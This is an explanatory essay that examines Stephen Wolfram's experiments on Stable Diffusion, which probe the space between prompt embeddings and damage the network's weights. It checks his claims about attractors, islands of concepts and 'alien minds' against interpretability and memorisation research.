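# Stephen Wolfram on Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds

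## What did Wolfram set out to show, and how does the image generator he used work?

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and computer scientist who founded the software company Wolfram Research and has spent decades studying what simple programs do. On 17 July 2023 he published an essay on his website, *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*, about how alien minds perceive the world, an old question in philosophy. He counts any mind that works differently from a human one as alien to some degree, so visitors from other planets are only a small part of his subject.

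Wolfram had long wondered about the mental imagery of alien minds, but he writes that he had no way to build intuition about it until AI gave him "an accessible form of alien mind". Engineers train an image generator to produce what people would expect, so a request for "a cat in a party hat" yields a picture of one. He calls such a system human-aligned, by which he means little more than that its output resembles what a person would come up with. If something inside the system is changed, it still produces a picture, because that is all it does. Wolfram takes this picture to be "in effect" the mental imagery of whatever mind the change has created. His qualification "in effect" is important because he offers no separate argument that the generator has a mind for the picture to reveal.

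Wolfram ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, he kept the network unchanged and altered the numbers that represent the prompt, moving away from those for a cat into regions that people have no words for. He calls these regions interconcept space. In the second, he kept the prompt and damaged the network by setting some of its weights (the numbers tuned in training) to zero or to random values. He calls this "artificial neuroscience" and compares it to studying what people lose after a stroke. Both experiments draw on his theory that every mind observes the ruliad, the entangled limit of all possible computations, from its own position.

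The essay was Wolfram's first project with the new Wolfram Institute, and he thanks two of its fellows, Nik Murzin and Richard Assar, for their help. He considered using text from a language model but chose images because, he argues, people can take in a picture they don't understand, whereas text they don't understand tends to turn into "word soup". The drawback is that somebody has to look at each picture and judge whether there is still a cat in it, and Wolfram concedes that neural networks trained as classifiers would make a better test.

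### From noise to picture

The generator was Stable Diffusion V1, which came out in 2022. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). According to Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1* page, it was trained on a subset of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. It has three parts: an autoencoder that compresses pictures, a U-net network that removes noise, and a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers.

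The autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses a picture into a small array called the image latent, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the picture from that array. A 512×512 colour picture has three values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. Its image latent is a 4×64×64 array, according to a printout in one of Wolfram's working notebooks on the Wolfram Cloud. That is 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the picture. Each cell of the 64×64 grid describes a block of 8×8 pixels with four numbers.

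In Stable Diffusion, this compressed form comes from an autoencoder that Rombach and colleagues trained first, by itself and without captions, to reproduce images faithfully. Wolfram writes that the form can come from training a network to associate images with captions, which is not how Stable Diffusion's was made. Rombach and colleagues distinguish perceptual compression, which discards fine detail that the eye barely registers, from semantic compression, which captures what a picture is composed of. The autoencoder handles perceptual compression, and the U-net handles semantic compression. An image latent is therefore a coarse picture, still laid out in space like the original, and contains little direct information about meaning.

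The U-net (the name comes from its shape, since it shrinks an array through successive layers and then expands it again) learns by undoing damage. During training, a program takes the latent *z* of a real picture, draws an array of random noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes the two:

*z*ₜ = *αz* + *σε*, with *α*² + *σ*² = 1.

The picture is nearly clean when *α* is close to 1 and almost all noise when *α* is close to 0. The U-net receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of *ε*, the added noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and *ε*, over an enormous number of pictures at every level of noise.

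Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from an image latent of pure noise. In each round, the U-net predicts the noise, the program removes part of what it predicted, and the slightly cleaner array goes into the next round. Early rounds set the broad layout, and later rounds add detail. The software Wolfram used runs 50 rounds by default. After the last round, the decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass. The same network, prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture.

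### How the prompt steers each step

The text encoder comes from CLIP, a system trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Stable Diffusion uses the text half of one version, ViT-L/14. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at each end, and produces 768 numbers for each token and marker. "A cat in a party hat" has six words and two markers, so its prompt embedding is an 8×768 array of 6,144 numbers.

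This network learns to match images with captions, though Wolfram describes it as learning to write them. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to write captions, but found that this scaled badly. A batch of a thousand images and their captions, for example, has a million possible pairings, and training pushes the embeddings of the thousand true pairs together and those of the false pairs apart. Wolfram's error matters little for his use of prompt embeddings, since captions that go with similar pictures still get similar embeddings, but it matters more for his account of how the prompt takes effect.

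The prompt enters the U-net through cross-attention. At several layers, each location in the developing picture produces a query, a short list of numbers, and the program compares it with a key computed from each token's row of the prompt embedding. The better the match, the more of that token's information flows into that location. So the row for "hat" can strongly affect one part of the picture and barely affect another. This process repeats at each of the 50 steps.

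By itself this steers rather weakly, and so the program adds a trick that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked out. At each step the U-net makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = *ε*(no prompt) + *s* × [*ε*(prompt) − *ε*(no prompt)].

At *s* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Wolfram's version sets *s* to 7.5 by default, which moves the picture much further in the direction the prompt was already moving it. The same network can make predictions with and without the prompt because its training sometimes left out the caption. CompVis, the group that developed the model, gives the rate as 10 per cent for the later V1 releases in its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*.

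In the main text of the essay, Wolfram gives a looser description. He writes that the AI generates reasonable pictures at random, "in effect continually checking" what the emerging picture seems to be of, and adjusts it towards the intended caption. An older method, classifier guidance, did something similar. A separately trained network scores the half-finished picture at each step, and the program nudges the picture to raise its score for the wanted label. Ho and Salimans wanted to remove the extra network, partly because training it was a nuisance and partly because they suspected that the method might work by fooling the classifier. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) also cites the burden of training classifiers as a motive for the change.

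*GLIDE* (2021) compares classifier-free guidance with steering by CLIP, a separate network that scores how well a picture fits its caption. Steering by CLIP raised CLIP's own scores more, as expected, but human evaluators preferred the classifier-free pictures for both realism (82.7 against −73.2, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players) and fit to the caption (110.9 against 29.3). Stable Diffusion V1 doesn't normally check its pictures against a caption network. The image half of CLIP, which would have to do the checking, plays no part in generating a picture from a prompt.

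Wolfram's description is still partly right. If both predictions were perfect, the difference between them would point in the same direction as a classifier would, towards pictures that are easier to recognise as fitting the prompt. Ho and Salimans call this an implicit classifier and say that it inspired the method, but they add that with real, imperfect networks the difference doesn't in general correspond to any classifier. In his appendix, Wolfram gets much closer to the mechanism. He mentions continual checking as something one could imagine doing, then explains that it is convenient to mix the description into the training of the denoiser, though he leaves out the exaggerated difference.

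Wolfram builds on the looser version when he suggests that human imagination may also involve constant checking, and that an impaired check could explain hemispatial neglect, in which stroke patients asked to draw a clock draw only one side of it. Stable Diffusion has no separate checker to impair, because the same U-net makes both predictions and any change to its weights alters both.

### Attractors

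Wolfram uses the idea of attractors to explain why an image generator turns noise into a picture. Attractors are final states that a system reaches from many different starting states. His first example is a mechanical system that comes to rest in one of two positions wherever it starts. He then trains a small denoiser on just two images, using a couple of million noisy examples, and feeds it pure noise. It always ends at one image or the other, depending on the details of the noise. He describes Stable Diffusion as the same process on a vast scale, with attractors that training has shaped to be "reasonable outputs".

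The toy example is sound, but it may not scale up in the way he implies. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) compares diffusion models with associative memories, systems that store patterns as low points in an energy landscape and recall them by moving downhill. The researchers trained models on increasingly large sets of images. With few images, each training picture sits at the bottom of its own wide basin, so the starting points around it lead down to it. With more images, basins appear whose low points match no training picture. With more still, most of the basins disappear, and new pictures lie on a continuous, almost flat surface. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also found substantial basins around memorised pictures and almost none around pictures the model had generalised to.

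Wolfram's two-image denoiser belongs at the memorising end of that series. A model trained on billions of pictures should sit mostly at the other end, though neither paper's experiments were on Stable Diffusion itself, and CompVis reports some memorisation of images that are repeated in the training data. Wolfram's own runs fit the flat surface better than the valley. In a Wolfram Cloud notebook, under the heading "The 'Pet Store'", he gave the cat prompt dozens of different starting noises, and he notes in the essay that different noise leads to a different final picture. A single cat attractor would have drawn them all towards the same cat. He also points out that the program makes its steps smaller and smaller, which forces it to come to rest, but shrinking steps would bring it to rest with or without a valley. "Attractor" is safest here as a name for the whole range of plausible pictures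 that training has made the noise flow towards.

### Two arrays that are easy to confuse

Anyone running the generator can therefore vary two sets of numbers without changing the network. The image latent is 16,384 numbers that start as noise and become the picture. The prompt embedding, 6,144 numbers for the cat prompt, guides all 50 steps and stays constant throughout. Wolfram used *StableDiffusionSynthesize* (2023), a function by Maria Sargsyan and Nikolay Murzin that takes the two as separate inputs. It also accepts a modified U-net, which is enough to run the damage experiments.

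Wolfram's best-known picture from the essay is a map of what he calls cat island, the region around the prompt in which the output is still recognisably a cat. A notebook for it on the Wolfram Cloud shows how he drew it. He generated one array of starting noise, from the random seed 33, and kept it. Then he picked two random directions, *u* and *v*, in the space of prompt embeddings, and for each point (*x*, *y*) on the map asked for the picture that belongs to

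*e*(cat in a party hat) + *xu* + *yv*.

Wolfram kept the noise fixed, so every difference between points on the map comes from the prompt embedding. If he had kept the embedding fixed and changed the noise instead, he would have got different pictures of cats.

"Meaning space", a heading in Wolfram's notebooks, describes what he explored more accurately than "latent space", because the image latent was the one thing he kept fixed. People often use the latter term for this kind of exploration, as a reader does in a comment under the essay. Wolfram says the space has 2,304 dimensions (3×768), which is correct for a one-word prompt such as "cat" with its two markers, but the full prompt in the notebook has 6,144.

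Wolfram didn't always keep the starting noise fixed. For a batch of random samples in another notebook on the Wolfram Cloud, he drew a new 70×768 embedding and new noise for each picture, so a difference between two of those pictures could come from either. The map of cat island is a cleaner experiment, but it shows where the cats stop for only one starting noise, and a different seed might move that boundary.

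## What is interconcept space, and what lies in it?

Wolfram's interconcept space consists of the prompt embeddings that don't correspond to any word or phrase. Embeddings are arrays of numbers that can vary continuously, unlike words, so there are infinitely many between the ones for "dog" and "cat", and hardly any of those have a name. The generator produces a picture for any array of the right shape, so Wolfram could sample the space wherever he liked.

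He started with the straight line from dog to cat. Each point on it is a weighted average of the two embeddings:

*e*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × *e*(dog) + *t* × *e*(cat).

The line from the dog to the cat is at the dog when *t* = 0 and at the cat when *t* = 1. Values of *t* above 1 extend the line past the cat, and the pictures there soon turn strange. The line from a plane to a cat passes through odd hybrids, with shapes that could be wings, a hat or ears.

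Wolfram next mapped two-dimensional planes through the point for "a cat in a party hat". Near the middle, the pictures are recognisable cats, though he calls some of them demonic. Further out, the cat disappears but a hat sometimes remains, and beyond that are abstract patterns with no obvious link to cats. Other planes through the same point gave different pictures arranged in much the same way. He concluded from this that describable concepts are small, roughly spherical islands in an enormous space.

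Finally, he filled whole arrays with random numbers. The most common result was a fairly uniform texture, made of a simple element repeated with breaks in the pattern. People were the most common recognisable subject. They often appeared in pairs or groups, their faces were wrong, and many were torsos without heads. There were also landscapes, a few cityscapes and, more rarely, interiors. Most of these scenes looked painted, whereas photographic pictures were more common close to the cat.

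Wolfram explains that this is still "human-aligned" interconcept space because the model learned from pictures that people chose to put on the web. He traces the torsos to fashion photographs. Food and other objects are also plentiful on the web, but he suggests that people show up more because a body always has roughly the same layout. To illustrate the training data, a draft notebook on the Wolfram Cloud picks 100 random entries from one LAION file of 939,123 entries and looks up matching pictures. The sample comes from LAION at large, not the subset used for Stable Diffusion, and is too small to show much about how common each kind of picture was.

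In his working notes on the Wolfram Cloud, Wolfram goes further than in the essay, writing that random positions "reflect what is imaginable to us humans", including things nobody has words for. But he describes most of the pictures in words without much trouble. "A headless torso in an odd dress" is a perfectly good caption. A point in the space that has no name may still produce quite an ordinary picture. In the notes he also asks an obvious follow-up question, "What prompts is it closest to?", which he doesn't answer in the essay.

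### How small is an island?

Wolfram estimates that each island fills perhaps 2^−2000 of the space, or about 10^−600. This sounds like a finding about how little of the conceivable world people have named, but most of it is geometry. If the island and the whole space are balls of radius *r* and *R* in *d* dimensions, the island's share of the volume is (*r*/*R*)^*d*. With Wolfram's figure of 2,304 dimensions, a share of 2^−2000 requires

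*r*/*R* = 2^(−2000/2304) ≈ 0.55.

So the island would extend more than halfway to the edge. On a flat slice through the centre, it would cover about 30 per cent of the disc (0.55²), so an island can look large on a map and still have almost no volume. Even an island that extended nine-tenths of the way to the edge would fill only about 10^−105 of the space. Wolfram doesn't explain how he got his number, so this calculation only shows what follows from it.

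The number of dimensions is also in doubt. The figure 2,304 fits a one-word prompt, but the full cat prompt has 6,144 numbers and the random draws have 53,760. If *r*/*R* stayed at 0.55, the island's share would be about 2^−5333 in the space of the full prompt and 2^−46,667 in the space of the random draws. The draft notebooks on the Wolfram Cloud are not always consistent. The one for the cat planes displays 8×768 for the prompt but 70×768 for a direction in the plane, and arrays of those shapes can't be added together. Another has a heading about the "concept point" for the single word "cat", which may be where 2,304 came from.

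A bigger problem is that the space has no natural edge. The numbers in an embedding have no upper limit, so *R* is a choice, and doubling it would divide the island's share by 2^2304. So the estimate depends on where Wolfram draws the boundary, and we can't use it to work out what fraction of possible concepts have names.

The islands may also look round because of how Wolfram's program picks directions. It shifts every number in the embedding by its own random amount. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all such directions are close to right angles to each other and to the direction from the cat to any other particular prompt. Moving along one of them amounts to adding noise to the prompt, and the edge of cat island is where the noise makes the cat disappear. The distance to that edge probably doesn't vary much from one random direction to the next. Directions that lead to other prompts could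 behave quite differently.

### What does a random array ask for?

During training, the U-net receives arrays that the text encoder has computed from captions. An array with 70 rows would normally come from a prompt of 68 tokens and two markers, and the encoder computes the rows in relation to one another. Wolfram's random arrays lack this structure because a program draws each of the 53,760 numbers independently. They almost certainly lie far from anything the encoder would produce. If so, the pictures may show how the network responds to a meaningless prompt, rather than concepts that have no names yet.

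Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024), in *No Training, No Problem*, give a reason to expect this. They wanted the benefits of classifier-free guidance, which compares predictions made with and without a prompt, for models that had never trained without one. Their solution was to replace the missing "no prompt" input with a random one. By Bayes' theorem, the effect of a prompt *y* on a noisy picture *z* splits into two parts:

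∇ log *p*(*z* | *y*) = ∇ log *p*(*z*) + ∇ log *p*(*y* | *z*).

Here ∇ is the direction of change to the picture that raises the probability fastest. If *y* is unrelated to *z*, the last term is zero and only the pull towards plausible pictures in general remains. Sadat and colleagues tried both random text tokens and Gaussian noise scaled to the size of a real embedding. On Stable Diffusion, the results looked almost identical to those of ordinary guidance.

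This doesn't settle what Wolfram's pictures are. Sadat and colleagues put the random array in the "no prompt" slot and kept a real prompt in the other, whereas Wolfram used the random array as the prompt. They also concede that the model wasn't trained on such arrays, so its predictions with them may not exactly match its unprompted ones. Guidance would magnify any mismatch, so a small, arbitrary difference caused by a meaningless array could greatly change the picture.

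Wolfram's maps show that the arrays have some effect on the pictures, although an array can change a picture without standing for a concept. The starting noise is the same everywhere on a map of cat island, yet the patterns far from the cat differ from place to place.

One way to test whether a random array stands for an unnamed concept would be to keep the array fixed and vary the starting noise. With the cat prompt, different noise gives different pictures, all of cats in party hats. If the random array stands for a concept, its pictures should also share something that distinguishes them from other random arrays' pictures. Comparing them with pictures made from an empty prompt would help too. Wolfram reports neither test, and his batch of random samples on the Wolfram Cloud can't replace the first because it never uses the same array twice.

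### Where the textures may come from

Wolfram suspects that some of what he found comes from the network. He attributes a grainy alternation of light and dark to its convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture. He compares the effect to repeated blurring and sharpening. He adds in his notes that many of the "non-human" results look like patterns from two-dimensional cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule, based on their neighbours' states.

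The resemblance may be more than superficial. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin by noting that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. At each step it would estimate how likely each training picture was to be the source of the noisy image, and move the image towards the most likely ones. As the image got closer to one of them, that picture's estimated probability would rise, until the image became an exact copy. New pictures must therefore come from learning the task imperfectly.

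Kamb and Ganguli attribute the failure to two constraints on convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that each pixel changes according to a small neighbourhood around it, and equivariance means that the same rule applies at every position. Different parts of an image can therefore move towards patches of different training images, forming a mosaic. In their simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. With 3×3 neighbourhoods, the constrained model produces a vast number of black-and-white patterns, limited only by the condition that each pixel matches the majority colour of the 3×3 patch around it.

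Given the same starting noise, the theory closely predicted the individual outputs of small convolutional models, with a median *r*² of about 0.94 to 0.96 for the best version on each of four datasets (1 would be a perfect match). It also reproduced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Late in the process, each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture becomes a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves there already are. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the edges of the image by wrapping it around, models trained on handwritten digits produced more texture and fewer digits.

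This looks much like Wolfram's repeated elements, and perhaps like his malformed people. But the theory covers small images generated without prompts, and Stable Diffusion also has attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For a small model with attention, the median *r*² dropped to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation. In many cases, attention seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. A meaningless prompt plausibly leaves more of the mosaic visible in Stable Diffusion, but nobody in this literature has tested that on Wolfram's arrays.

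### Can the generator copy its training pictures?

A mosaic of small patches is different from a copy, and Wolfram plays down the chance of copies. He writes that even the most photographic outputs won't come directly from the training set, because training "grinds up" images into statistical properties. In the appendix, he assumes that the network is too small to store all its training pictures explicitly. That is reasonable, but the network may still store some of them.

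Six months before the essay, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces its training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million pictures. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same one. They confirmed 94 copies by a strict pixel measure and 109 once they included near-copies identified by eye. That is roughly one for every 3,200 captions, even though they had chosen the images most likely to be copied. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. They found no copies when they tested the 10,000 most unusual training images.

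So Wolfram is right about the typical picture and wrong to rule out copying altogether. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) cites earlier findings that the prompt strongly affects whether a model reproduces a training image, so using random arrays instead of captions, as Wolfram does, might make copying less likely. However, *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to extract memorised images from Stable Diffusion without prompts, captions or access to the training set. This takes a deliberate procedure, so it doesn't suggest that Wolfram's samples contain copies, but it does show that the model stores images that can be recovered without a caption.

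### Points without words that do work

The best evidence for Wolfram's view comes from textual inversion, a technique that finds useful points that no existing word represents. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) used three to five photographs of an object, such as a particular mug or toy, and invented a placeholder word for it, S*. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word, until prompts like "a photo of S*" helped the network remove noise from those photographs well. This took about two hours per object.

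The new word then behaves much like a real one. A prompt can use it to put the object on a beach or in an oil painting, and a learned word can also stand for an artist's style. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe the same objects for an artist, in up to 12 or up to 30 words, and the generator did worse with those descriptions than with the single learned word. One of the objects, a mug shaped like a skull, is very hard to describe well enough for someone to recreate. So some points in the space have a stable visual meaning but no name.

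However, Gal and colleagues used photographs to search for these points, and they changed the text encoder's input, so the encoder still processed the new word together with the rest of the sentence. Wolfram bypassed the encoder by changing its output. Gal and colleagues also used an earlier latent diffusion model with a different text encoder. The further their learned word moved from real words, the better it captured the object but the worse it combined with other words. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the same weakness and tries to fix it by pulling the learned points back towards familiar concepts.

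Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found part of the reason. An embedding has a length as well as a direction, and the embeddings of learned words often reach a length above 20, compared with about 0.4 for real words. An embedding that long overpowers the rest of the prompt, so a request for a particular dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat. Meaning lies mostly in the direction. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by direction are "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg", while its nearest neighbours by straight-line distance are unrelated fragments of text. When Kim and colleagues fixed the length and learned only the direction, they could also move smoothly from one learned concept to another.

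That is a reason for caution about maps like Wolfram's, which use straight-line distance, although Kim and colleagues studied the encoder's input and he mapped its output. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, raises a similar doubt about the image side of diffusion models. In earlier work, she and her colleagues found that an older type of generator placed colours near each other when people see them as similar, but that diffusion models did not. Neighbouring points in a continuous space therefore need not have similar meanings.

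Primavera De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar, has also explored these regions. She argued in 2026 that prompts confine people to a small "promptable" part of a model's space, limited by what people have named and by training that favours pictures people already like. She describes a surrounding band of slightly wrong but legible forms, then forms that follow the model's own logic, and finally noise. This is close to Wolfram's island and ocean. She uses her own software to search outside the promptable region, and reports that most of what she finds is "either ugly or dull", and that only rarely is something both new and meaningful. She also believes that patterns far enough out no longer reflect the training data. That is hard to reconcile with Kamb and Ganguli's account, in which even very original pictures are mosaics of patches from the training data.

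Delisha Agarwal tried the same idea with text in a July 2025 student project, available on the Wolfram Cloud. She blended the embeddings of two texts and looked for the existing text closest to the result. Halfway between "cat" and "fish", the nearest animal names after those two were "angelfish" and "snake". When she used encyclopedia entries instead of names, the same blend led to the western lowland gorilla and the woolly mammoth, but the code appears to search the earlier list of names by mistake, so that result is probably meaningless. Agarwal acknowledges that she didn't manage to build true text diffusion, which would generate new text from noise. Her search could only return existing text, and she relied on a language model and a simple word-prediction program to turn it into something new.

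## Does altering the network show what an alien mind would imagine?

In his second set of experiments, Wolfram always used the prompt "a cat in a party hat" and changed the network, in which he counts 391 modules and nearly a billion weights. That fits the U-net of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has 860 million weights according to *BK-SDM* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2023).

### What happened to the cat

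Wolfram first "knocked out" one module at a time by setting all its weights to zero, then ran the generator as usual. Quite a few knock-outs did very little, perhaps changing the expression on the cat's face. Others produced a different cat or hat, moved the cat (sometimes with impossible paws) or changed how the picture was rendered. Some produced a very odd cat, some a structured picture with no cat, and some mostly noise with shapes on top. Zeroing certain modules, including the very first and the very last, left only random noise. Wolfram sorted the pictures by eye and gave no counts, so we don't know how common each outcome was.

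The design of the U-net probably explains both extremes. Many of its blocks add their output to their input, as Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) describe in *One-Step is Enough* for a related model. If such a block adds nothing, its input passes unchanged to the next one. The last module doesn't add its input to its output, so if it outputs only zeros, the U-net predicts no noise, the program removes none, and the decoder receives the starting noise, at most rescaled. The picture then shows the random numbers that the program drew at the beginning, and it's hard to see how those could be anyone's mental imagery.

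Wolfram then zeroed increasing numbers of randomly chosen modules together. After the cat disappeared, the pictures became steadily stranger, ending in either apparent randomness or what he calls barren "zeroness". Randomising the weights in a module, which he compares to a tumour rather than a stroke, usually gave similar results.

He also changed all the network's weights at once. In one experiment he mixed in randomness, increasing it in steps of 1 per cent, and compared this to drugging an entire brain. In all three runs, the cat faded away in much the same way. He also scaled the weights down towards zero in 1 per cent steps, and in another run scaled them up, which eventually made the pictures "a bit 'psychedelic'".

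### How far does the stroke comparison go?

Wolfram writes that the cats degrade "a little like" the clocks drawn by patients with hemispatial neglect. The two cases are alike only in that damage to part of a system can spoil a drawing without preventing it. Those patients neglect one side of space, whereas knocking out a module of the U-net affects the whole picture, because its layers apply the same weights at every position.

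Neuroscientists learn more than this from strokes because they compare patients across several tasks. If one injury impairs speech but not face recognition, and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. Wolfram altered the network in hundreds of ways but tested the changes only on the cat prompt, so he couldn't tell whether a module matters for cats, for animals in general or for every picture.

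### Sudden changes in simpler systems

In an appendix, Wolfram looks for the same behaviour in systems that are much easier to understand. The first is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *ax*(1 − *x*). If *x* settles down, it must settle at a value that the map leaves unchanged:

*x* = *ax*(1 − *x*), so *x* = 1 − 1/*a*.

At *a* = 2.9 this gives about 0.655, and almost every starting value ends up there. Close to that point, each step multiplies the remaining error by 2 − *a*, or −0.9, so the error switches sign every time and slowly shrinks. At *a* = 3.1 the multiplier is −1.1, so the error grows, and the number ends up alternating between about 0.558 and 0.765. The change from one final value to two happens at *a* = 3.

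Wolfram says that the image generator often shows similar discontinuous changes when he varies a parameter smoothly. In the logistic map, a slight change in the rule can alter where the process ends up, but only the number of final values jumps at *a* = 3. The values themselves move apart gradually and are still only about 0.02 apart at *a* = 3.001. Even the number jumps only if the map runs forever. The generator performs a fixed number of continuous operations, so a small enough change to its weights must make a small change to the picture. The apparent jumps are probably steep but continuous changes that 1 per cent steps are too coarse to reveal.

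His second example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change colour by the same rule. Each cell has one of four colours, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, so a table of 64 values defines the rule. With the original table, the row settles into fixed stripes. Wolfram changed one randomly chosen value at a time and, with a couple of exceptions, got roughly similar stripes. When he changed more values together, the patterns stayed roughly similar for a while and then became much more random. A likely reason is that a changed value has no effect unless its combination of colours occurs, and changing more values makes it more likely that at least one will have an effect.

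The automaton is a good model of how the cat pictures degrade, since both tolerate some alteration before they collapse. It doesn't explain what the damaged pictures contain, because nobody trained it on anything. It also weakens the case for treating the degradation as a sign of a changing mind, because a table of 64 numbers breaks down in much the same way, and few people would say that such a table imagines stripes.

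### Do different parts of the network have different jobs?

Wolfram compared the effects of knocking out modules in different parts of the network and mostly saw "no obvious correlation" between a module's location and its effect. Researchers using more controlled methods have found considerably more order.

The closest equivalent to his experiment comes from Kim, Song and colleagues, who removed blocks from Stable Diffusion's U-net to make the model smaller and faster. They measured the change in scores for picture quality and fit to the prompt. Removing the entire middle stage, without retraining, cut the number of weights by 11 per cent and barely affected the pictures. The outer stages, which work on the image at higher resolution, were much more important. *NanoSD* (2026) cites three other projects with similar findings about the deepest stages. A block's position therefore helps predict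 how much harm its removal will do, and Wolfram's result for the first and last modules fits this pattern.

Predicting the kind of harm is harder. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, scrambled a key part of the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched it. They copied the activity of one U-net layer from an undamaged run into the damaged one and checked whether the match returned. Layers that could restore it were spread across the U-net, which partly supports Wolfram, but the set of layers depended on what was missing. The first self-attention layer, for example, could restore an artist's style but not an object, an action or a colour. In the text encoder, by contrast, a single layer mattered for all four. Wolfram's knock-outs would have missed that layer if they were confined to the U-net, as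 the number of weights suggests.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, asked instead which layers need to receive the prompt. They gave most cross-attention layers a prompt naming an artist and gave a few neighbouring layers one that asked only for a painting. If the artist's style vanished, those few layers controlled it. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two adjacent layers were enough for style and another two for objects. In SDXL, a larger successor, between three and five of the 70 layers were enough. DeepFloyd, another image generator, was less consistent, with different layers controlling its pictures of the British monarch and the US president.

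The two studies are compatible, because information can enter at a few layers and then spread. They also suggest why zeroing whole modules is so imprecise. A module can contribute to many things at once, and *CASL* (2026) describes image representations as heavily entangled, with strong activity often reflecting a mixture of attributes.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity *h* inside the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

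*h* ≈ *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + …, with most of the *s* values equal to zero.

Each *f* is a feature, a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers can add or remove it while the generator runs. Surkov and colleagues did this for four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. One block seemed to set the composition, another added details, and a third handled colour, texture and style. They couldn't identify a clear role for the fourth, the middle block, and changes there had little effect. Editing tests supported the roles of the detail and style blocks, but few of the features selected for those tests came from the composition block.

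The effect of altering a network depends on when the change is made as well as where. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, a close relative of the model Wolfram used. By changing features early in the process, they could move objects around the picture. In the middle, they could change the style but no longer the layout, and by the end they could alter only fine texture. Wolfram's knock-outs last for the whole run, so their results combine any effect a module has on layout early on with any effect it has on texture later.

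*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) used a single dictionary across four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. As a picture formed, the activity linked to a concept shifted from an early block towards later ones. One feature responded to cats, dogs and horses alike and followed the animal's body. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse, something else, such as a person, could appear in much the same shape and position, because the rough layout was already in place. Something similar may have happened in Wolfram's pictures that kept a definite structure but no longer showed a cat.

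These dictionaries are incomplete. Lei and Yao's dictionary accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the activity it describes, and artistic styles were too widely distributed for them to remove cleanly. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn that interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it can control the picture. Still, the evidence is strong enough to show that the network has some internal organisation, which Wolfram's method was too coarse to find.

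### Is a damaged network a different mind?

Even a perfect map of the network's functions wouldn't show that damaging it produces an alien mind. A bat's brain is organised around the bat's own senses, history and needs, so it isn't like a human brain with parts missing. Wolfram's altered network has no senses, history or needs of its own. It still uses what it learned from pictures that people put on the web, and it still receives an English prompt about a cat in a party hat. Training a new generator on very different material, such as infrared pictures from a moving animal's point of view, would come closer to creating a different way of seeing.

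Random changes to a network don't always just damage it, though. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to all the weights of large language models. Many of the altered models did better than the original at some tasks and worse at others, and such models were more common when the original was larger. If the same is true of image generators, a slightly altered one might be better at some kinds of images and worse at others, rather than just damaged, which would help Wolfram's case.

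It would help only to a limited extent. Gan and Isola also trained a small network to continue simple curves, such as waves and straight lines. When they trained it on several types of curve, its altered versions produced many different continuations, but these followed the types of curve in the training data. When they trained it only on straight lines, the altered versions hardly differed. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, question whether the weights need to be altered. They left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to a language model's scores for possible next words. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the weights. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting.

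Wolfram's results also count against the idea that each alteration creates a new mind. He mixed different random numbers into the network in each of three runs, and the pictures faded in a very similar way every time. Three different minds should presumably have had different imagery.

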